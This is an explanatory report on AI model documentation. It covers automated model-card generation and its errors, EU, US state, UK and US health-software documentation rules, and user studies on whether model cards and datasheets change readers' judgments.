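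Results for combinations of groups were still missing from 41 cards, most likely because nobody had run the tests. Even for the best-documented models, then, a reader could almost never find out whether a model fails older women more often than other people, and better writing can't supply that figure. The last two rows show the opposite problem, because the developers had put their recommendations in the card and often nowhere else.

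### How software writes a card

Toma and colleagues call their system MCGenie. It produces a card in five steps:

1. Copy the model's files, without the existing card, and add its research paper.
2. Remove files that say little in words, such as the model's weights.
3. Summarise files that are too long. At first, only 26 of the 48 collections fitted into the language model's input.
4. Give everything to the language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) with the template and a description of what belongs in each section.
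5. Have it cite a file for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" where the files contain no answer.

The research paper was by far the most useful source. Removing the technical configuration files made little difference.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among several language models. One reads the documents in short passages and marks which field of the card each passage helps fill in. Three others independently write drafts from the marked passages. An editor, a larger model from a different family, checks the drafts against the sources, removes unsupported claims and merges the rest.

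Zhang and colleagues used this process to build a benchmark of 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets. They then tested how well ten language models could write such cards from the research paper alone. Completeness was defined as

completeness = fields filled in both the generated and the reference card / fields filled in the reference card

If the reference card has 20 completed fields and the generated card has 15 of them, completeness is 75%. This doesn't measure whether the 15 entries are correct, so other language models also rated each card's faithfulness to its source from 1 to 5. Some of the results for model cards were:

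| Language model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.08 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.97 | 73% |

The best model rarely invented anything but left out 21% of the fields. On average, the models filled in more than 70% of fields on basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethics and maintenance. Human authors largely neglect the same fields, and for a similar reason: the source documents contain little about them. Giving the best model the code repository and the Hugging Face page as well hardly improved its cards, so Zhang and colleagues suspect it had trouble finding facts scattered through long texts.

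The benchmark has weaknesses. Language models wrote the reference cards, and two experts gave a sample of 100 an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5. The top-scoring model had also selected the evidence for these cards, which may have favoured it.

### Errors in generated cards

Toma and colleagues had language models check MCGenie's cards against the files they cited. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had between one and three faulty sections out of about 34, and usually just one. The errors were of three kinds:

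- **Mismatches with the source (about 60%).** The card gave a wrong dataset size or training setting, for example.
- **Unsupported inferences (about 23%).** In one case, MCGenie concluded from a model's name that it specialised in a particular language.
- **Citations that the checkers could not confirm (about 17%).** In half of these cases the checkers had not received the complete file, and in the other half the sources contradicted each other.

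Some mistakes therefore began with the developers. The paper on the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary of 250,680 entries, but the model's configuration file gives 250,880. MCGenie used the second figure but cited both sources. An attentive human author might have noticed the conflict and asked which figure was right.

The true error rate could be higher or lower, because no person verified the errors that the checkers reported, and one of the two main checkers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards. The generated cards also resembled the developers' own, with an average similarity of 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same content. That score compares the general meaning of two texts, so a card with one wrong number would still score high.

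MCTidy, the team's other tool, also produced invented statements, although it has the simpler task of moving an existing card's text into the standard template. A person compared its output with the original cards, using checklists with a median of 69 facts per card. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, and 1.9% of subsections contained misplaced text. But 10.2% of subsections contained something that the developer had not written or had meant differently.

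These additions were most common under intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. The tool tended to expand the list of users to "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards it copied the template's description of the ethics section as if it were the developer's answer, and for one DeepSeek model it added general claims about safety practices. Toma and colleagues consider most such additions vague and low-risk. That judgment is too generous for the claims about safety practices, since a reader may rely on a precaution that nobody took.

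### Time saved and time spent checking

A Hugging Face employee wrote 42 detailed cards by hand for Liang and colleagues' experiment on downloads, taking 40 minutes per card on average. At that rate, writing cards for the 613,000 models without one would take about 409,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of full-time work. Nobody will do this by hand, so most of these models will realistically have no card unless software generates one.

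For a single developer, the time saved depends on how long it takes to check the draft. Checking 34 sections at one minute each would take 34 minutes, so the draft would save almost no time. At 20 seconds each, checking would take about 11 minutes. MCGenie's citations help because the developer can go straight to the source. Without any checking, about 460 of every 1,000 cards would contain an error if the rate in Toma and colleagues' test held. The rate might well be higher for ordinary models, which often lack the research paper that MCGenie relied on most.

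Whether an unchecked model card is better than none depends on which of its statements are wrong. A slightly wrong vocabulary size rarely does harm, but an invented intended use can be worse than an empty field, because readers cannot see that the information is missing. A survey that searches for keywords would also count the invented entry as a completed field and record it as progress.

Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes than those in these 2025 tests. They still can't report a test nobody ran, or identify a developer's intended uses unless the developer wrote them down. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation applies here too.

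Software is more reliable when it records facts as they arise, as AutoTrain does with emissions and IBM's product does with training details. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues recommend treating a generated card as a preliminary draft for an expert to review. A developer could accept the technical sections after a quick check against the cited files, but write the sections on intended uses, known failures and ethical risks themselves.

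## What the law requires to be documented, and who may read it

The law usually doesn't require developers to complete a Hugging Face model card, but governments now require documents for some systems and usually decide who may read them. As of early December 2026, the EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models apply, but those for high-risk systems do not. California requires reports from developers of the largest models. A US rule on prediction tools in medical software is in force but ends on 28 December.

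### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of products such as medical devices. The loan-scoring service with the faulty payslip reader would belong to it. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, will have to write technical documentation before putting such a system on the market. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

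- the intended purpose, the version and the way the system interacts with other software
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- "datasheets" on the training data, covering their provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning
- accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and the measures for human oversight
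- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- a plan for monitoring the system after its sale

Much of this is close to the voluntary formats, but the signature is an addition, and it gives an investigator someone to question. Providers must explain why their performance metrics suit the system, so a developer who reported only the most flattering error rate would have to defend that choice. But Annex IV does not specify which groups to compare, so the loan service's provider could still leave applicants from small firms out of the comparison.

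National authorities can read this file, as can notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale. The applicants will not see it. The lender gets a shorter document, the instructions for use, which covers the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. For many of these systems, the public can read an entry in an EU database.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have begun. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

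Systems already on the market by the new dates, and later copies of the same model, stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes. If repairing the payslip reader counted as a significant change, its supplier would have to meet all the documentation requirements.

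### Changes to the file and its readers

The Omnibus changed how some companies fill in Annex IV, but not the annex itself. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, may use a simplified form that the European Commission has to design and notified bodies must accept. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small mid-caps it is now the lower of the two. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

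Other changes help information move between companies. If a firm adapts another company's document reader to make loan decisions, the reader becomes a high-risk system and the firm becomes its new provider. The original provider must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. A statement about out-of-scope uses, which is only advice on a model card, therefore has a legal effect here.

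Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information they will provide. Arnold and colleagues had hoped that market pressure would make suppliers document their components. This legal duty gives a small firm a stronger claim against a large supplier, although they must still negotiate the details. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

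The Omnibus slightly reduces what the public can see about systems that providers consider not high-risk even though their use is on the list of high-risk uses. Providers must still register these systems, but the entry no longer includes a short summary of their reasons. A journalist or a rejected applicant can see which legal exemption the company claimed, but not why it thinks the system qualifies. The provider must keep the full assessment, which national authorities can request.

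Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity or health, which makes disaggregated evaluation harder. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process this information to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in the Omnibus extends the legal basis to other developers and users of AI. They may process sensitive data for this purpose where strictly necessary, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work and they delete the sensitive data afterwards, but the amendment does not require them to test for bias.

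### General-purpose models in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock* counts them among the duties that the Omnibus did not substantially move. Article 53 requires separate documents for different readers:

| Document | Reader | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, design choices, training data and their provenance, computing power, energy use |
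| Information for integration (Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own products | Tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, types of input and output, basic facts about the data |
| Summary of training content | The public | Main sources of the training data |

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also document their evaluations, adversarial tests and alignment training for the authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Chae and colleagues cite this figure as the threshold above which the Act mainly requires disclosure of safety risks. The threshold for the three basic documents is much lower, because the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

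The Model Documentation Form in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 combines Annexes XI and XII. Each entry shows whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies, so a developer can record a fact once and send it only to those entitled to it. According to the European Union, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that signatories comply with the law, but developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

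The public summary follows a compulsory template, in which large developers list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content. They give the amount of text only in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The summary could help a publisher find out whether a developer used its website, but it does not replace a datasheet.

The pharmacists' chatbot from the section on ancestry shows how the duties divide along a chain of models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model usually becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the parent has 70 billion parameters and learned from 5 trillion tokens, its training took

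6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 7 × 10²³ operations. One pass through 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The company would need about 170,000 passes to reach the threshold, so it doesn't have to produce any of the three documents.

The parent model's developers may have to provide only the public summary. Free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from Annexes XI and XII, but not from the summary. Developers use its template to list the general-purpose models that generated any synthetic training data. The hospital might therefore learn the teacher model's name from the summary, but it would not learn that nobody had checked the teacher's scores.

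The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Office can inspect companies' offices, order explanations and require companies to preserve documents. A company that withholds information the Office has formally ordered can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

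### California, New York and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When they release a new model or substantially modify an old one, they must publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact them.

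Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may put all this in a system card instead of a separate document. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer can comply without giving error rates for any group or describing its training data.

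SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This prohibition doesn't cover an inflated score on a mathematics test. Mitchell and colleagues had to rely on the integrity of whoever wrote a model card, but under SB 53 the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Being caught in a false statement might hurt such a company more than the fine.

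New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach. It is due to apply from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The first part of the record explains in plain language what the tool does and why. The second covers the responsible team, the role of human decision-makers, the data, the model's performance and the risks. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so there is no fine for failing to publish.

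Compliance was slow at first. Departments had been required to publish records since early 2024, but in January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33. Nobody outside government had a full list of the tools in use, so outsiders couldn't work out what share of them had been recorded. A citizen who finds no record can't tell whether a department uses no such tool or has failed to report one.

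### The US rule on predictive health software

The United States came closest to making the model card itself a legal requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, sets the standards for certifying medical record software. ONC (2024) revised the criteria for software that supports clinical decisions, and from January 2025 developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis. These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

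The duty covers tools that a developer supplies as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Certification is voluntary, but software needs it to qualify for incentives in federal programmes, Healthcare Dive reports. A developer that fails to comply therefore risks losing a certificate that most customers want. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The government originally argued that all these users should have the same basic information to judge whether an algorithm is fair, valid, effective and safe.

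In December 2025, under a new administration, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the agency then scaled back its plans significantly. The final rule of October 2026 removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It still ends the model card requirements on 28 December, the effective date given in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

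Developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools as a condition of certification. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), this ends federal certification checks on how developers monitor models for drift.

The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule, the agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments on the issue opposed the removal. Some commenters objected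 that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams responsible for buying tools and overseeing their safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

That objection is strong. Suppose a purchasing committee reads the cards for two competing sepsis tools once and chooses between the tools based on what the cards contain. The chosen tool then assesses 200,000 patients, and no doctor ever opens its card. Bedside use would be zero, although the card had affected every patient. Low use by clinicians is a good reason to stop requiring a display during care, but a poor reason to stop giving the hospital the information. The example doesn't show that committees actually use the cards this way.

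The argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because many of these tools fall outside its review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts instead. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Object | Compute threshold | Main reader | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
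| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A whole AI system | None | Regulators and notified bodies; users get instructions | Usually up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | A model | About 10²³ operations; more duties above 10²⁵ | Regulators, downstream developers; the public gets a summary | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | A model at release | More than 10²⁶ operations | The public | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
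| UK transparency standard | A tool used by a public body | None | The public | No fine |
| US health-software rule (until 28 December 2026) | A predictive tool in certified software | None | Users of the software | Possible loss of certification |

European regulators have the best access to detail. California requires a public report, but it contains much less, and a developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. None of the five regimes requires anyone to publish a complete datasheet.

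### Which voluntary fields became duties

Intended use has become a legal duty more widely than any other part of the model card. Developers must describe it in some form under all five regimes. Other fields have fared less well:

| Field in the voluntary formats | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|
| Provenance of training data | EU, mostly for regulators; the US health rule |
| Results by group | EU high-risk systems; the US health rule |
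| Known limits and failures | EU high-risk systems; the US health rule; risks in UK records |
| Energy use | EU general-purpose models, for regulators |
| Source of funding | The US health rule |
| Random seed, number of settings tried | Not named in any of the five |
| Confidence intervals for each group | Not named in any of the five |

A regulator could ask for the details in the last two rows under the EU's broad headings of "design choices" and "testing", but they have no field of their own, so a developer could omit them without leaving one blank.

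Chae and colleagues also identify gaps in how existing regulation covers a model's ancestry, the origins of its alignment training and its observed behaviour. The EU's documents partly fill these gaps. The training summary covers synthetic data, and Annex XI requires information about alignment and testing for the largest models. But a developer who wants to build on a smaller open-weight model still has no legal right to the history that Chae and colleagues' safety card would contain.

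### Burden and secrecy

The cost argument is strongest for small firms, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. If a file costs €50,000 to prepare, that is 5% of revenue for a firm with €1 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with €1 billion. The EU's simplified form is meant to reduce this burden. But a firm's size is a poor guide to how many people its product can harm, since a ten-person company can sell a credit model to a large bank. The form will be a good compromise if it shortens the descriptions and keeps the test results.

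The estimated savings from the US health rule are harder to use as evidence. Pennic puts them at $108.1 million a year from 2027, indefinitely. At the government's discount rate of 7%, that is worth $108.1 million/0.07, or about $1.54 billion today, close to the official $1.55 billion. But the estimate covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria that have nothing to do with model cards. It also counts savings for developers without subtracting what hospitals may spend getting the same information themselves. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software's makers, welcomed several of the changes as good for developers and healthcare providers, but its statement doesn't mention the cards.

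ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market and give healthcare providers more choice. That is plausible, but providers benefit less from the added choice if they can't compare the products.

The usual compromise on secrecy is to let regulators read documents that are withheld from competitors. This protects trade secrets better than publication does, and regulators can still check a developer's claims. But the people affected then depend on the regulator to act and to tell them. For example, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a trial in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the public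 found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

Those records included results from Texas, where the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers had therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. Patients and doctors had an interest in that figure, which contains no trade secret. European law partly addresses this concern. When the AI Office finds that a company under its supervision has broken the rules for AI systems, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty, but the technical file behind the decision can stay confidential.

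## Direct tests of whether documentation changes readers' judgments

The dispute over the US health-software rule turned on whether anyone opens the model cards. Opening a document is only the start. Researchers who test documentation on people have measured four different outcomes:

- noticing: the reader opens the document, or spots a problem because of it
- understanding: the reader can say what the model does and where it fails
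- well-placed trust: the reader relies on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong
- choice: the reader picks another model or dataset, uses it differently or drops it

A study that measures only one outcome may reveal little about the others. Suppose a hospital manager learns from a model card that a model often misses sepsis in children, but still buys it because the hospital treats only adults. Another manager reads only the card's title and buys the same model because a long card looks professional. Counting purchases would not show that only the first manager had learned about the model's weakness.

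### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, mainly tested what participants noticed. The experiment, which also appeared as a paper in 2021, involved 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students. In the scenario, a fictitious chain of jewellery stores wanted software that would find faces in its security footage and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd supplied 171 training photographs and deliberately skewed them, so that about 89% showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed men.

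Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to also receive a datasheet in Gebru and colleagues' format. According to the datasheet, the data were heavily white and male, and the people shown had not necessarily consented to publication of the images. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the material and make a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, the last being whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

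| First mention of an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet without encouragement, although three of them remarked on its length and set it aside before returning to it. The participant who never opened it was also the only one who never mentioned a problem.

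Unprompted mentions were about twice as common with a datasheet (64% versus 33%), but the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect, a split at least this unlikely would still occur about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Boyd would have needed about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The recordings are better evidence than the totals. Four of the seven made their first remark while reading the datasheet. Another engineer read all of it but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Three of the six remarks that the datasheet prompted came during technical passages, such as how the data were selected, which supports Bender and Friedman's belief that a factual description helps readers foresee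 problems.

Every participant without a datasheet mentioned a problem once the interview began. They evidently knew about such problems already, so the datasheet may have worked mainly by showing participants that ethics was part of the job. A colleague who asked about ethics might have the same effect, as Boyd also suggests. Both groups may have been unusually alert because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd.

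The evidence that the datasheet changed engineers' choices is weaker. The four engineers who suggested replacing the photographs with another dataset all had the datasheet. But an engineer without one considered stopping the project, and an engineer with one argued that false alarms would cost the store less than missed thieves. A datasheet can supply facts about the pictures, but readers still disagree about how to weigh an innocent shopper's interests against the theft of a ring.

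### What analysts understood from a model card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first showed draft cards to ten experts in machine learning, ethics and language technology. All ten doubted that an analyst without special training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it.

The researchers then recruited 20 such analysts, who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. They showed them the published card for a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did:

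- Four thought that it classified text in some general way, but could not say what its outputs would be.
- Two thought that the parent model also judged sentiment.
- One mistook the training dataset for the model.
- One gave no answer.

Three of the analysts who answered correctly were unsure of their answer. Not knowing what a model does is a more basic failure than misreading an error rate, because someone who doesn't know what the model does can't tell whether its error rates matter.

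The analysts next saw an interactive card that stated the model's task prominently, used less jargon and let readers type in their own sentences or upload data. It also showed results for groups such as women or veterans, with a warning if a group had too few examples. Such a warning could have helped one of the experts, who had concluded that the model did well for one group before noticing how small the group was.

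Of the 20 analysts, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But all 20 had studied the standard card first, and the researchers had demonstrated the new one to them, so they knew more about the model by then, whichever card was better. A fairer comparison would show half of the analysts the standard card first and the other half the interactive card first, and ask everyone the same factual questions. The analysts were also judging their own understanding, and the published results don't include a matching count of correct descriptions after the second card.

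The comparison also doesn't show that interaction was what helped, because the new card differed in its wording, layout and warnings too. Crisan and colleagues point out that developers could add many of these changes to an ordinary card. Adding a plain sentence at the top about what the model does would take almost no effort.

The interactive card helped less with ethical questions. Only four analysts said its ethical examples could stimulate discussion. One read "bias" as a technical term unrelated to discrimination, and another asked how a reader was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would create a false sense of security.

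One analyst would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if the information was hard to find. That is long enough to read roughly half a percent of the average system card of September 2026, which takes about two hours to read.

### Concerns that developers leave out of the card

*Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024) examines how developers write model cards, because readers can respond only to what the developers wrote down. The researchers asked eight developers to design a system that scores applicants for either a loan or a university place, and to complete a model card for it. The developers thought aloud as they wrote and answered questions afterwards. The researchers then classified every spoken or written remark about ethics.

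Of the 142 remarks, only 31 (22%) were in the cards. The gap was wider for some subjects than for others:

| Subject | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical or unethical choices in development | 22 | 4 |
| Undesired consequences | 14 | 2 |
| How much the system should decide by itself | 13 | 7 |
| People whom the system affects | 9 | 0 |
| The developer's own responsibility | 5 | 0 |

Some gap is natural, because people thinking aloud try out ideas they later reject. But the developers also left out conclusions they had reached. One said it would be "a little unethical" to ask loan applicants for their address, but decided to include it anyway. In the card, this developer warned that the model might rely on a spurious link between address and income, without calling this an ethical problem. Another developer reported removing age because using it wasn't fair, but age remained in the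 card's list of variables.

When the researchers asked, all eight said they had left out nothing relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the form may not suit such thoughts, or that developers hesitate to put their views on sensitive subjects in writing. The second explanation fits Gebru and colleagues' experience with product teams, who avoided legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section.

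The study is weaker evidence on whether writing a card makes developers reflect. More than half of the remarks (77) came up in the last two sections, on ethical considerations and on caveats, so the headings probably directed the developers' attention. But the researchers had given everyone a summary of bioethical principles beforehand, and this part of the study had no group that worked without a card. The eight developers came from one university programme and were designing imaginary systems, with no employer who might object to what they wrote.

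### New cards and downloads on Hugging Face

Liang and colleagues measured whether model cards affect which models people choose in their ordinary work. Alongside their survey of model cards, they added new cards to 42 models on Hugging Face and tracked whether downloads changed. The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who was also one of the paper's authors wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words.

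For comparison, the researchers randomly drew 92 control models that met the same conditions and left their cards alone. They recorded weekly downloads for three weeks before and three weeks after each upload, and analysed them with a method called difference-in-differences:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the upload, so 1.10 means a rise of 10%. T is 1 for models with a new card and 0 for controls. P is 1 after the upload and 0 before. Putting these values into the equation gives four averages:

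| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | β₀ | β₀ + β₂ | β₂ |
| Models with new cards | β₀ + β₁ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ | β₂ + β₃ |

The estimated effect of the cards, β₃, is the change among models with new cards minus the change among controls. If controls gain 5% because the platform is growing, and models with new cards gain 15%, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the new cards.

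The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Models with new cards | 26 | 16 |
| Week of upload | 7 November 2022 | 14 November 2022 |
| Change in their downloads | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) |
| Change among controls | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) | No significant change |

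In the second batch, the difference from the controls was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In the first, larger batch, β₃ was close to zero, at −0.2 percentage points (2.2 − 2.4).

The paper's abstract reports that adding cards is "moderately correlated" with an increase in weekly downloads, but it does not mention that the batches' results disagreed. If every model is weighted equally, downloads of the 42 models rose by about 12% on average, and the second batch accounts for nearly nine tenths of that rise. If each batch is instead weighted by the precision of its estimate, as is common when researchers combine studies, the average is about 3%. Neither figure subtracts the change in the controls, whose downloads rose by 2.4% in the first batch.

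Liang and colleagues suggest that the small sample or the Thanksgiving holiday, when fewer people would have been downloading models, may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The small sample is the more convincing explanation. With 16 models, one model that tripled its downloads because a popular tutorial mentioned it would raise the batch's average by 12.5 points. The holiday is less convincing because it fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, and would also have affected the controls, whose downloads rose slightly.

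The study also drew its control models at random but did not randomly assign which models received a card. If the treated models were already gaining popularity, the estimated effect of their new cards would include that growth. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that anyone had understood a card. A longer page may be easier to find through a search engine, and some programs download a model automatically whenever they start. A good card can also reduce downloads. Suppose 1,000 people download a model each week, and it is unsuitable for 300 of them. A new card states the model's limits plainly, so 200 of those 300 decide not to download it, while 100 more people whom the model does suit decide to use it. Weekly downloads fall to 900, but the number of people the model suits rises from 700 to 800.

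### More information and more trust

Higher trust in a model isn't always better. Suppose someone follows a model's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. One document changes these figures to 90% and 50%, and another changes them to 90% and 70%. Readers of the second document follow more advice and would probably report more trust, but only the first document helps readers tell good advice from bad.

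In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Depending on the question, participants got no advice, a model's recommendation alone, or a recommendation with four short videos. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of picture and its output for that question. The first three resemble the contents of a model card.

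| Correct answers | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| After right advice | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| After wrong advice | 21.9% | 35.4% |

People thus followed most of the wrong advice, even in the crowd task, which they usually got right on their own. When they had to watch all four videos, they followed the advice more often than when they saw only the advice, by 3.7 percentage points for animals and 8 for crowds. Only the increase for crowds was statistically significant. They followed both right and wrong advice more often, and their accuracy on questions with wrong advice did not improve.

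Stated accuracy made no measurable difference either. It ranged from 72% to about 90% across the sets of pictures, but people who had watched the accuracy video did not follow the model more often when the figure was higher. This counts against the expectation that readers will trust a model the right amount if its card's results section includes an accuracy figure.

The experiment was harsh in one respect. Suresh and colleagues chose the questions so that half of the advice was wrong, far more than the model's usual error rate. A participant who believed the accuracy video had good reason to follow almost everything. If the animal model had been right 80% of the time, as in ordinary use, and people had behaved as in the table, they would have answered

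0.8 × 90.7% + 0.2 × 21.9% ≈ 77%

of the questions correctly, well above the 58.7% they managed alone.

But participants also overlooked signs that particular advice was unreliable, such as a dark photograph or very low and nearly equal probabilities for the two animals. They rejected only 28% of such advice in the animal task and 41% in the crowd task. After watching the video about the model's output, people with more mathematical knowledge tended to reject unreliable advice about animals more often, while people with less tended to accept it more often. Most of these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the same documentation may help readers who know more mathematics and mislead those who know less.

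Other experiments reviewed in *Misplaced Trust* had similar results. In one, people followed recommendations more often when they received extra information, even if it was fake. In another, people who could see a model's variables and weights were less able to correct its mistakes.

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, found that information had a larger effect on stated choices. They gave 20 students screenshots from IBM software that builds models automatically, here for approving loans. Each student saw, in random order, the ordinary screens and a version that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had created new variables from that data.

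| | Ordinary screens | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
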